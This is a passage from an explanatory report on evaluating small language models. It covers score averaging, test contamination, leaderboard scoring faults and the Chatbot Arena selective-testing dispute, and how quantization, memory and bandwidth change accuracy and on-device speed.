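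The first average counts every test once, and A scores higher. The second averages the knowledge tests into one score first, so that knowledge, arithmetic and code count equally, and B scores higher. Both methods are reasonable. Papers often call the first kind "unweighted", but it gives the most weight to the subject with the most tests. Five of the 12 tests in the *LFM2 Technical Report* are in mathematics, so mathematics gets 42% of the weight in its average.

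The choice of tests also changes which model leads in Alibaba's comparison of chat-tuned models. MNN-Pocket has the best average over 11 tests, with 50.0, and MiniCPM4-0.5B comes second with 46.8. One test is the team's own Chinese translation of IFEval, where MNN-Pocket gets 74.6% and MiniCPM4 gets 30.3%. Without it, MiniCPM4 leads by 48.5 to 47.5. But the list also includes two similar Chinese exams, C-Eval and CMMLU, and MiniCPM4 is far ahead on both. If we drop CMMLU as well, MNN-Pocket leads again, by 48.4 to 46.5. Someone choosing between the two would do better to ignore the average and consider whether the app needs a model that knows facts or one that follows instructions.

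The *Compact Language Model Index* publishes the weights it uses to combine test scores, so readers can try others. Commonsense tests count for half of the total, science for a quarter and grammar for a quarter. LFM2 350M and Qwen2.5 0.5B share first place with scores of 43.2 and 43.0. If all six tests had equal weight, LFM2 would lead by 39.2 to 37.3.

### Memorised questions and practice questions

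Contamination means that a model's training data contain test items or close copies of them. The model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. A developer may instead train a model on the test's format, using thousands of other word problems or other four-option questions. That can teach a real skill, and few people would call it cheating, but it makes scores hard to compare if one model has had much more of this training than another.

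In the best-known check for contamination, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K in difficulty and number of steps (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on this new test, GSM1k, than on GSM8K, while the strongest models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it.

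The evidence is weaker for recent small models. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) tested 72 models on GSM8K and other benchmarks, and on sorting lists of 8, 16 or 32 randomly generated numbers, which no model could have memorised. Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B score about the same on GSM8K (46.8% and 46.2%), but Qwen sorts 2.6% of the lists correctly and SmolLM2 sorts 16.8%. Contamination could produce this pattern, but so could a difference in skills, because sorting 32 numbers mostly requires keeping track of the list.

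The *LFM2 Technical Report* allows a closer comparison because it also covers GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. Qwen3-0.6B falls from 36.5% on GSM8K to 9.1% on GSM-Plus, while LFM2-350M falls from 30.1% to 22.2% and ranks higher on the altered problems. Qwen's larger drop could reflect memorisation, but some of it may come from how the model writes its answers. According to the appendix, Liquid AI marked GSM8K leniently, accepting any reply that contained the right answer, and marked GSM-Plus strictly.

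Developers can also remove test items before training. Liquid AI deleted chat-tuning examples that shared exact word sequences with benchmarks, then used a second filter for paraphrases. Outsiders have to trust that such filters worked, unless they test the model on text newer than its training data. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) takes this approach, using a test with no answers to memorise or format to practise. It scores base models on how well they compress recent text, a measure closely related to bits per byte.

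Task choice still affects the rankings there. Among the nine models with roughly 3 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-4B-Base ranks first overall and Gemma 3 4B seventh, but ten of the 14 kinds of text are scientific papers or code. On the other four, which include news, Gemma 3 4B has the best average and Qwen3.5-4B-Base ranks eighth.

Some training methods come close to training on the test. To train MNN-Pocket, Alibaba's team had AI agents repeatedly sort the model's wrong evaluation answers into detailed categories and write new training examples for the weak ones. The agent that wrote the examples couldn't see the test questions, and it screened its output for leaks. This isn't contamination by the usual definition, but the 116,600 new examples target weaknesses that the tests revealed, so the model's scores may improve more than its performance on unmeasured tasks.

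### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared more than 50 base models to measure how much training on material similar to a test could affect scores. They adjusted for the amount of computation used in training and found that models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 17 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. After they fine-tuned every model on the same practice questions for each test, the newer models' advantage almost disappeared, so most of it had apparently come from earlier training on similar material.

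One general remedy proposed for training on test material is to fine-tune every model equally before testing. The remaining differences should then reflect what the models learned elsewhere.

Alibaba's team did something similar for a practical task, extracting opinions from Chinese reviews of cosmetics. They trained ten models on the same 3,229 reviews with the same settings. The F1 score combines the share of a model's extracted opinions that are right with the share of all opinions that it found. Eight of the ten models also took the 11 general tests without this extra training:

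| Model | Average of 11 tests, as released | F1 on reviews, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MNN-Pocket-0.3B | 50.0 | 80.2 |
| MiniCPM4-0.5B | 46.8 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.3 | 77.5 |
| ERNIE-4.5-0.3B | 32.0 | 76.7 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 31.3 | 76.2 |
| Hunyuan-0.5B | 31.2 | 77.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 18.4 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.4 | 72.2 |

Gemma 3 270M is 44 points behind MNN-Pocket in the first column and 8 behind in the second. The columns measure different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole change in the gap to fine-tuning. Gemma's 6.4 is also suspiciously low because it includes 6.8% on C-Eval, a four-option test on which random guessing would score about 25%. This suggests that the scoring program failed to parse many of its answers.

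The second column, which ranks the models after equal fine-tuning, suits a developer who plans to fine-tune a model for a single job. It would mislead someone who wants to download a model and use it as it is, because that person relies on the training the model's developer already provided, and equal fine-tuning hides differences in that training. Equal fine-tuning also doesn't remove contamination, since a model that has memorised test answers may still retain them afterwards.

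### Do general tests predict useful work?

The table also shows that a general average can be only a loose predictor of performance on one task. Spearman's correlation between the two columns is 0.67, below the roughly 0.74 needed for statistical significance with eight models. MiniCPM4 has by far the best C-Eval score, 68.0%, but ranks sixth of the eight at extracting opinions from Chinese reviews.

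Bsharat and colleagues designed Mobile-MMLU because MMLU asks about things like professional law, which people rarely look up on a phone. Their questions average 31 words, compared with 47 for MMLU, and cover such matters as how to remove oil stains from a driveway. They tested 22 models on both benchmarks and on Mobile-MMLU-Pro, a harder subset. Six of the models show how the results differ:

| Model | MMLU | Mobile-MMLU | Mobile-MMLU-Pro |
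|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-10B | 71.6% | 54.3% | 49.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 68.7% | 63.7% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.4% | 68.1% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.3% | 50.2% | 42.0% |
| Exaone-3.5-2.4B | 58.1% | 53.7% | 47.7% |
| Granite-3.1-2B | 54.3% | 48.1% | 42.2% |

Across all 22 models, Spearman's correlation between MMLU and Mobile-MMLU is 0.85. MMLU is therefore a decent guide to which models are broadly strong or weak at everyday questions, but a poor guide for choosing between models with similar scores. Falcon3-10B ranks third on MMLU but eleventh on Mobile-MMLU, where it falls behind Qwen2.5-3B, a model less than a third of its size. Both benchmarks are too large for sampling noise to explain such changes in rank.

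The Pro version is biased against the small models used to filter its questions. To make it harder, Bsharat and colleagues removed questions that these models consistently answered correctly, then ranked the same models on the remaining questions. The four smallest models used for filtering, including Phi-3.5-mini, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, score 7.5 to 8.9 points lower on the Pro version. The seven other models in the "mobile-friendly" group lose 3.4 to 6.7 points. The filtering is probably why Granite-3.1-2B narrowly overtakes Llama-3.2-3B.

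Mobile-MMLU is also less realistic than its topics suggest. GPT-4o and o1-preview wrote the questions, and three large models chose the correct answers by vote. The options can be paragraphs of about a hundred words that differ in only a few details, such as whether to put a tourniquet above or below the wound. Someone with a bleeding leg needs the model to write the answer, which is a different skill from picking it out of a list.

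The little evidence available suggests that a model can score higher on knowledge tests but lower on writing tests. Huang and colleagues report that MobileLLM-Flash 1.4B beats the 650M version on the knowledge test MMLU by 47.9% to 35.4%, and on the summarising test TLDR9+ by 16.9 to 14.9. The smaller model wins on Open Rewrite, a test of rewriting text, by 46.8 to 40.1. Summarising and rewriting tests usually measure how many words a reply shares with a reference text, so the smaller model may score higher because it changes less of the text it is given. A developer would have to read some of the rewrites to find out.

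Neither MMLU nor Mobile-MMLU would reveal some faults that matter in apps that pass a model's output to other software. *Less Is More* (2026), on building a word game with a model that runs on the phone, lists several that occur when small models write JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. A model may wrap the JSON in formatting marks, translate the field names into the user's language, stop partway through, or produce valid JSON with the wrong content.

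A model's licence can keep it out of a comparison, however well it performs. Qwen2.5-3B scores highest of the 11 mobile-friendly models on Mobile-MMLU, but *WRAVAL* (2026), an evaluation of small models as writing assistants, leaves it out because the model's licence forbids commercial use.

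## What public leaderboards fixed and what they distorted

When one organisation tests every model, developers no longer choose the benchmarks, prompts or averaging method. The largest such effort for open models was Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which covered more than 11,000 models from 2023 to 2025, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page. It removed many of the differences that make scores from separate papers hard to compare. But any fault in its scoring program affected thousands of scores at once, and some models lost far more than others.

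### One setup for thousands of models

Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the leaderboard began when one of the company's teams tried to compare published models and found it nearly impossible. Developers had released scores without the code that produced them, and most had picked prompts or settings that gave their own model the best chance. The team decided to run the models itself and ask each one the same questions in the same order.

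Anyone could submit an open model to the Open LLM Leaderboard. Every model ran through the same version of EleutherAI's Harness, on the same hardware in Hugging Face's computing cluster. The results and the models' replies were public. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* still holds about 7,000 sets of results from the leaderboard's first version.

Each paper's table covers a small selection of models. By June 2024 the leaderboard listed about 7,400, including users' own fine-tuned versions that no paper would have covered. Because these results all came from one setup, Hugging Face could plot the whole field over time, and it saw a strong trend towards smaller models with better scores.

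Scores were comparable only within the leaderboard, because EleutherAI kept changing the Harness and people who ran a newer version themselves got different numbers.

By 2024 the tests had become less useful because the best models had reached human-level scores on several of them, and some developers had trained on data that included GSM8K or TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In June, Hugging Face replaced all the tests with six harder ones: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, the hardest problems from MATH, BIG-Bench Hard (23 varied tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions and detecting sarcasm) and MuSR (murder mysteries and other puzzles about 1,000 words long). *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news report on the change, found that some models moved up or down by as many as 59 places.

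The harder tests suited large models better than small ones. Hugging Face noted that few models of any size beat random guessing on MuSR. Llama-2-7B scored 8.72 out of 100 overall, and nearly half of its points came from IFEval. It scored between 1 and 4 on GPQA, MATH and MuSR, so a developer comparing models of that size learned little from half of the tests.

Hugging Face also began rescaling scores so that chance counted as 0. In its example, model A scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40, so A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. Rescaling turns A's 52 into 4 and B's 40 into −20, so A still leads, with an average of 2 to B's −5. The post instead puts B ahead, 5 to almost 0, but B averages 5 only if the leaderboard counts every score below chance as 0.

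Rescaling confused people who tried to check the results. In *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a forum user reports an MMLU-Pro score of 18.61 for Llama-2-7B, while the leaderboard gave 9.57. These are the same result before and after rescaling, since MMLU-Pro has ten options, which makes chance 10%, and (18.61 − 10) ÷ 90 is 9.57%. The user's IFEval score also differed, at 18.48 against 25.19, but rescaling can't explain that because IFEval has no chance level. The user may have used a different version of the IFEval score.

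### Right answers that the leaderboard rejected

When the new tests started, Hugging Face noticed that chat-tuned models sometimes did much worse on MATH than their base models. It suspected that chat tuning damaged mathematical ability, partly by making the models too wordy.

Users who read the models' published answers found another cause. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes passed on a Reddit comment that the model's answers were right but the leaderboard had counted them all as invalid. The staff replied that the model didn't follow the format of the solved examples in the prompt, and that chat-tuned Llama 3.1 models had the same problem.

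The test had 1,324 problems, and each prompt included five solved examples. Every example ended with "Final answer is", the answer, and "I hope it is correct." The scoring program looked for that wording, converted the answer into a mathematical expression and compared it with the answer key. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists right answers that the program lost at each of these steps:

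| Step | What the model wrote | What the old program did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | "So it's" followed by 1/9 | Found no answer |
| Finding the answer | 5, inside a typeset box | Found no answer |
| Converting it | 100% | Could not read the percent sign |
| Converting it | Two intervals joined by a union sign | Could not read the intervals |
| Converting it | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Read only the 0 |
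| Comparing it | k = 1, where the key had 1 | Judged them different |
| Comparing it | 0.333333, where the key had 1/3 | Judged them different |

A strict teacher might side with the old program on the last one. The others are plainly correct.

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the scoring program with Math-Verify, which handles all these cases, and rescored the 3,751 models submitted since June. On average, a model got credit for 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 percentage points.

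Had every model gained 4.66 points, the ranking would have stayed the same. But the old program had cost some models far more than others:

- recorded accuracy = true accuracy × share of right answers that the program recognises

The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, so the old program had recognised fewer than half of their correct answers. The scores of DeepSeek models almost tripled. The program had recognised little more than a third of their correct answers because they usually put the answer in a typeset box. Both estimates assume that the program rarely accepted a wrong answer. A model that solved 50% of the problems but formatted its answers like DeepSeek's would have scored about 17%, below a model that solved 20% and always put its answers in the expected sentence.

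Nvidia's AceMath models took over the top of the mathematics ranking, with models derived from Qwen just below them. The first four places in the overall ranking didn't change, but some models rose by 200 places or more. MATH was only one of six tests, so the average gain of 4.66 points added less than 0.8 to a model's overall score. A model whose mathematics score rose by 24 points gained 4 overall, which could move it past many models with similar scores. Two hundred places is about a twentieth of a list of 3,751, but someone who reads only the first page could easily have missed a good model.

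The original version of the leaderboard also had a shared error. Its GSM8K test treated a colon as the end of the reply, so if a model began with something like "Let's work through this:", the test cut it off before it gave an answer. Several models from the Chinese company 01.AI scored 0 on GSM8K for this reason, but did decently on the hard MATH problems.

Central testing spread these errors widely but also made them easy to repair. Hugging Face changed three lines of code and corrected every entry. If hundreds of developers had each used the old program in their own papers, most of the wrong scores would still be in print.

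A scoring rule can also distort a ranking when it works as intended. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that the leaderboard's tests generally gave no credit for "I don't know". The ranking therefore favours models that guess over models that answer "I don't know", and anyone building an app for medical questions would probably want the opposite.

### Submitting many versions and keeping the best

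A popular ranking also gives developers a reason to keep trying for a higher score. Hugging Face found that users sometimes submitted many variants of a model at once, and that some high-ranking entries had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning and merging (combining the weights of several models into one).

Suppose a developer tests several equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. Each score differs from the true accuracy by chance, and the highest usually overstates it. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the expected gain depends only on the number of versions and the standard error. The last column is for a model with 60% accuracy on 500 questions, where the standard error is 2.2 points.

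| Versions tested | Expected gain of the best, in standard errors | Gain on 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.4 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.9 points |

The gain is smaller when all versions answer the same questions, as they did on the Open LLM Leaderboard. But picking the version that happens to suit those questions still inflates the score, and rerunning them won't reveal the inflation.

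On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Each version of a model gets its own votes, and a statistical method turns them into a score. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the Arena of letting a few big companies test many private versions of their models and publish only the best. They examined battles from January to March 2025 and found 27 private models from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Many of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena. As an experiment, Cohere submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model that can read images. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other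 models between them.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena, which runs the site, objects that the two scores have overlapping confidence intervals. The intervals do overlap. They extend about 21 points either way, so if they are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points and a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who keeps the better score benefits from that chance. With that standard error, the best of ten identical copies would on average score about 17 points above the model's true score.

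The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the calculation above, 11 points from 50 versions corresponds to a standard error of about 5. Gains as large as the simulated ones would require a typical spread of 27 to 65 points between versions, far more than chance would produce with thousands of votes.

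LMArena says that Singh and colleagues chose this spread arbitrarily. They simulated versions that really differ in quality, so picking the best is partly good product development. In Cohere's second experiment, two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is a little larger than chance would normally produce, which suggests that such differences exist. The unfairness would then lie mainly in who had the opportunity to test. LMArena says that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, that it published this policy in March 2024, and that it helped Cohere test nine models in 2025.

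LMArena is right that the part of a score gain due to luck shrinks as new votes come in. A lucky gain of 11 points from 3,000 test votes falls to about 5.5 points after another 3,000 fair votes. LMArena promised that if a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted it to go further by limiting private versions, perhaps to three at a time, and publishing every score.

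Collecting more votes won't fix a ranking if the tested model isn't the one people can download. Willison (2025) quotes the Arena's statement that the version of Llama 4 Maverick it had ranked was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena then added the released version as a separate entry.

There is little evidence that private testing inflated the scores of small open models. Singh and colleagues saw only one private test of Gemma 3, Google's open family at the time, and most of Google's other private tests were of its closed Gemini models. Small models were instead at a disadvantage because voters saw them less often. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while models from Ai2 appeared in no more than about 3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. That is reasonable for a website, but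 it leaves weaker models with fewer votes and wider confidence intervals.

Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, and that 64% of those 205 were open. A retired model's score is based on old prompts and opponents, so comparing it with a new model's score is risky.

The dispute over the share of open models on LMArena's leaderboard is mostly about what counts as open. LMArena rejects the claim that the share is only 8.8% and puts it at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' paper attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models that publish only their weights, for a total of 38.6%.

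### Rankings as a way to find candidates

Leaderboards are still useful despite these problems. Hugging Face hosts far more models than anyone could test, and a ranking is a quick way to find a few worth trying. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* rightly argues that reviewers can start with a ranking but should not stop there.

The argument for screening is strongest when scores are off by only a few points. A developer who plans to try five models on a phone anyway will still find the best one if it ranked fourth instead of first. But the developer will never try the best model if it ranked 250th because the scoring program couldn't read its answers, which is the kind of fault that Math-Verify fixed.

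The overall average is a poor column to sort by. Hugging Face recommended looking at the tests closest to the intended use, such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA for knowledge or IFEval for following instructions. A terrible score on one test is also suspicious when the model does well on the other five. With the models' replies public, a few minutes of reading would have been enough to correct Qwen's mathematics scores.

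### Community Evals and what central testing provided

Testing every model centrally takes a lot of compute. In January 2025, T145 asked about the backlog in *Are no models being evaluated due to the lighteval/MATH-Hard dataset being unavailable?*, and the leaderboard's staff answered that the cluster was full. On 13 March the leaderboard stopped taking submissions, with 4,576 models on its second version. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the leaderboard's creators said they stopped because models had improved at reasoning and at acting as agents, which the six tests didn't measure.

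That reason applies more to large models than to one that summarises messages on a phone. The next day, burtenshaw welcomed the change in a post on Hugging Face's site because many groups could now share the work instead of relying on one company. A user replied angrily that people who trained their own models no longer had anywhere to compare them with others. De Paolis (2025), in *LLM Evaluation Framework*, offered a partial substitute, a program that lets people run the leaderboard's tests on their own computers, including on models quantized to 4 or 8 bits.

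Hugging Face's own successor, described in *Community Evals* (February 2026), collects scores instead of producing them. Benchmark owners register a benchmark on the site with a file that defines the task and how to run it. Developers store their scores alongside their models, and the site gathers them into a leaderboard for each benchmark. Anyone else can propose a score for any model and link to a paper or a log of the run, and the site labels these scores "community". It also keeps a history of every change.

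This solves the problem of the full cluster, and one faulty scoring program no longer has to affect every entry. It also gathers scores that used to be scattered across papers and model cards. Hugging Face acknowledges that the system won't stop developers from training on test sets or make benchmark scores match real performance.

But much of what made the old leaderboard useful is gone. According to *Evaluation Results*, Hugging Face's documentation for the system, an entry needs only the benchmark, the task and the score. The date, the source and notes on the setup are optional. Hugging Face expects results to follow the benchmark's definition, but readers can't check this from a bare "41.2% on GPQA Diamond". Entries with a "verified" badge come closest to the old central testing, because the badge shows that the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with Inspect AI, the evaluation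 program that the benchmark files are based on.

Developers can also reject or hide scores that other people submit for their models. They may have good reasons, since anyone can submit a faulty result, but a missing score could also be a bad one. Singh and colleagues described the same problem of selective publication in the Arena. On the old leaderboard, developers couldn't simply hide a score they disliked.

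Corrections would also be harder. Hugging Face could rescore 3,751 models because it had tested them all itself. If someone found a similar fault in a popular scoring program today, they would have to work out which entries had used it, and many entries don't record that. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the Every Eval Ever project, sees its common format for results as a complement to Community Evals. The format would help if people filled in the details, but it can't recover model replies that nobody saved.

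The new leaderboards have a size filter that is useful for choosing a small model, with limits that include 1, 3, 6 and 12 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* lists the information available for each entry, which doesn't include confidence intervals, numerical precision, speed or memory use. The Arena publishes vote counts and confidence intervals, but its votes measure which reply people prefer, not whether a model would fit on a phone. *Hugging Face introduces leaderboards to evaluate model performance and trustworthiness* describes the LLM-Perf Leaderboard, which measures latency, speed, memory and energy use. A developer who wants a model's accuracy with its margin of error, as well as its speed and memory use, has to combine figures from different leaderboards, and those figures may come from versions with different numbers of bits per weight.

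## How quantization, software and hardware change the results

A small model's published accuracy and its speed on a phone may come from two different versions of the model. Researchers usually test accuracy at 16 bits on a data-centre card, while most people with a phone or a small board run a 4-bit version. Huang and colleagues, for example, list each model's accuracy and its speed on a Galaxy S25 in the same table row. They quantized every model to 4 bits for the speed tests but don't mention quantization when describing the accuracy tests. A model running at the listed speed may therefore be less accurate than the table shows.

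### From 16 bits to 4

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, use the simplest version. A program cuts the weights into groups of, say, 128 and finds the smallest and largest weight in each group. With b bits per weight, it then computes:

- step = (largest − smallest) ÷ (2^b − 1)
- code = (weight − smallest) ÷ step, rounded to a whole number
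- restored weight = smallest + code × step

Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45. At 4 bits the step is 0.05, so a weight of 0.12 gets code 8 and comes back as 0.10. At 8 bits the step is about 0.003, and the same weight comes back as 0.1206. A single weight of 1.20 would double the 4-bit step for the whole group. Smaller groups limit this damage, but each group stores its own step and smallest value, at 16 bits each. A "4-bit" model therefore takes 4.25 bits per weight with groups of 128 and 5 bits with groups of 32.

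Khan and T tested copies of Qwen3-0.6B on 8,398 questions from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, using letter scoring. All the quantized copies in this table use groups of 128.

| Copy | Accuracy | Answers that differ from the 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 49.6% | 5.0% |
| 8-bit | 49.5% | – |
| 6-bit | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| 4-bit | 36.8% | 50.6% |

At 3 bits, accuracy fell to 24.6%, which is no better than guessing.

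Most people use less crude rounding than the 4-bit method that lost 13 points, so a loss that large isn't typical. *Hydra* (Taherin, Taghipour Anvari and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with 1.2 to 8.5 billion parameters in the formats that llama.cpp users download. The popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 points on WinoGrande and 0.4 on HellaSwag, and by at most 2.4 points. The 8-bit and 6-bit formats changed the averages by 0.2 points or less.

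Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree so much. Even the smallest model in *Hydra* has twice as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B. Q4_K_M uses about 4.5 to 4.8 bits per weight on average, with more bits for the weights that matter most. The tests also differ, and quantization may damage a very small model's ability to link an answer to its letter before it damages other abilities. For models above a billion parameters, a good 4-bit format probably lowers scores by about a point on tests like these. That is enough to reverse a close ranking, since one model may lose 2 points and another none. Neither study tested long chains of reasoning, so this estimate may not apply to them.

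Quantization also lets a larger model fit into the same memory. Khatib, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware*, found that a 5-bit Mistral 7B, despite its smaller file, answered slightly more MMLU questions correctly than a 16-bit Llama 3.2 3B.

### Different answers, same average

In Khan and T's test, the 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B answered about 420 questions differently from the original, but its accuracy changed by only 0.1 points because nearly as many answers became right as became wrong.

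Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They tested two models from Cloudflare that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to decide what a customer wants. Over 31,275 questions, the Q4_K_M version of the 27-billion-parameter model got six fewer right than the 16-bit version. But about 1,000 of its answers were different: 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. The quantized 9-billion-parameter model got 114 fewer right, with 527 answers going from right to wrong.

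On a subset of 2,400 questions, Q4_K_M changed 139 of the smaller model's answers and 84 of the larger one's, while an 8-bit format changed 21 and 25, respectively. When Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted a server running another 4-bit format, 20 and 22 answers changed. The effect of Q4_K_M is therefore well above the usual numerical noise, and that of the 8-bit format is barely above it.

Other kinds of test give similar results. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) covers reward models, which score other models' replies. In one based on Llama-3.2-3B, plain 4-bit rounding changed 3.0% of decisions, while accuracy fell by 0.34 points, which was not statistically significant. The choice of 4-bit method mattered more than the choice of model. Plain rounding changed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many decisions as the NF4 format. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports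 that 21% of replies on one bias test changed without a significant change in the overall score.

Most of these changes cancel out, so someone who only wants to rank models can ignore them. But a developer who has checked the 16-bit model's answers to 200 important questions should check the 4-bit version's answers to the same questions.

### How much memory a model takes

By the rule from the first section, the weights of a model with 4 billion parameters need 4 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 8 GB of memory at 16 bits and 2 GB at 4 bits. Only the 4-bit version will load on a phone that gives an app about 5 GB.

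The running model's cache, known as the key-value cache, comes on top of this. For each token so far, it holds two lists of numbers from every layer, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look back at the text. Storing them saves the model from computing them again for each new token:

- cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, each with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers, so at 16 bits its key-value cache takes about 0.15 MB per token. A text of 18,000 tokens takes 2.7 GB, more than the model's 4-bit weights. Phi-3.5-mini has slightly fewer parameters, but its older design has 32 layers, each with 32 key-value heads of 96 numbers, and the same text would take 7.1 GB. Some runtimes, the programs that execute a model on a device, can also quantize the cache.

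Whether a model fits in memory depends on more than the size of its 4-bit weights. When Lu and colleagues set Qwen2 models to their maximum context length of 131,072 tokens, the cache and working memory took up 85% of the memory used.

### Why memory bandwidth limits writing speed

A model works in two phases. During prefill it processes the prompt, and during decode it writes the reply one token at a time. For each new token, the processor has to fetch all the active weights from memory, and on small devices this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second, therefore sets a ceiling:

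- tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ data read per token

With a bandwidth of 50 GB per second, the 4-billion-parameter model can generate at most 50 ÷ 8 ≈ 6 tokens per second at 16 bits and 50 ÷ 2 = 25 at 4 bits. Real speeds are lower. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots with a peak bandwidth of 205 GB per second, Taherin and colleagues measured about 129 GB per second when running a 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B.

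A speed of 25 tokens per second is faster than most people read, so it is fine for a short answer, but it can be too slow for a reasoning model. Qwen3-1.7B typically writes about 18,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, which would take 12 minutes at that speed.

The larger model would need even longer for a reply of that length, because it has to read the growing cache as well as the weights. By the end, Qwen3-4B would be reading 4.7 GB per token instead of 2 GB, and its maximum speed would have fallen from 25 to about 11 tokens per second. The whole reply would take at least 20 minutes.

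Measurements differ on how much long texts slow a model down. Taherin and colleagues found that speed changed by only a few percent in most cases as replies grew from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. But Huang and colleagues saw Llama 3.2 1B slow from 39 tokens per second with a text of about 1,000 tokens to 14 with 4,000 on the Galaxy S25's main processor. The cache is too small to explain this, since it would add less than a fifth to the data read per token. Slow arithmetic on the phone's processor seems a more likely cause, and heat may have contributed.

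### Why reading the prompt is different

In prefill, the model processes many prompt tokens at once and uses each weight it fetches from memory for all of them, so speed is now limited by how fast the hardware can do arithmetic. A 4-billion-parameter model needs roughly 2 × 4 billion × 1,000 = 8 trillion operations to process a 1,000-token prompt, regardless of the number of bits per weight.

Lu and colleagues ran a 1.1-billion-parameter model on a Jetson Orin NX, which has a graphics processor, and on the main processor of a Meizu 18 Pro phone. The Jetson was 40 times faster in prefill but only 1.84 times faster in decode, so its overall speed advantage depends on whether an app mostly processes input or generates text.

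Quantization also speeds up prefill and decode by different amounts. For Microsoft's Phi-1.5, Q4_K_M cut decode time per token by half on average, but it cut prefill time by only 13% with a 50-token prompt.

Prompt length mainly affects the wait before a reply starts. When Taherin and colleagues lengthened prompts from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, the wait grew by a factor of 5.0 to 5.7. On the Galaxy S25, Llama 3.2 1B took 4.5 seconds to start replying to a 1,000-token prompt and 27 seconds for a 4,000-token prompt. Lu and colleagues used 50-token prompts in most of their speed tests, so their waiting times would be a poor guide for an app that summarises long emails.

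Batch size can make a speed figure meaningless for a phone. A server that answers 32 people at once reads each weight from memory once per step for all of them. If each person gets 25 tokens per second, the server's total is 800 tokens per second, but one person running a model on a phone won't get that speed.

### What the four usual measures leave out

Time to first token is the delay between sending the prompt and receiving the first piece of the reply, and it consists mostly of prefill. A test that includes loading the model overstates this delay. In one set of tests in *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026), the first run took 11.9 seconds to produce a token and later runs took 1.3 seconds. Another mistake is to stop the timer before the graphics processor has finished, since the program hands it work and carries on immediately.

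Tokens per second should be the number of tokens written divided by the time spent writing them. But Renney, Trad and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud to Edge*, divide by the total time, including the wait for the first token. Their replies are only 100 tokens long, so including the wait changes which model appears faster. On a Jetson Orin Nano, they report 9.6 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 9.1 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Without the waits of 1.4 and 2.2 seconds, the speeds are about 11.0 and 11.4 tokens per second, respectively.

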